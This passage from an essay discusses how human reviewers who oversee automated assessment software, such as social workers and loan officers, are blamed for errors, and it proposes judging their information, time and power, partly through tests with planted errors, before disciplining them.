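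Htin points out that social workers who use software to assess families can be blamed whatever they do. They can be accused of ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, or of enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. A loan officer is in a similar position, though with less at stake.

Such employees rarely end up paying damages, because employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence at work. The employee is more likely to lose their job or professional licence, or to be prosecuted. These consequences do little to prevent the next error if the people who set the workload and the system's cut-off change nothing.

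An employer or a court should find out whether a reviewer had the information, time and power to prevent the harm before blaming them. The loan officer who saw only a summary of the mixed-up credit file did not have the information. Tests with planted errors would help in less obvious cases. If the lender's officers miss 40 per cent of the planted errors on average, an officer who missed one real error may have done the job as well as anyone there. In that case, the lender should change the job before it disciplines the officer.
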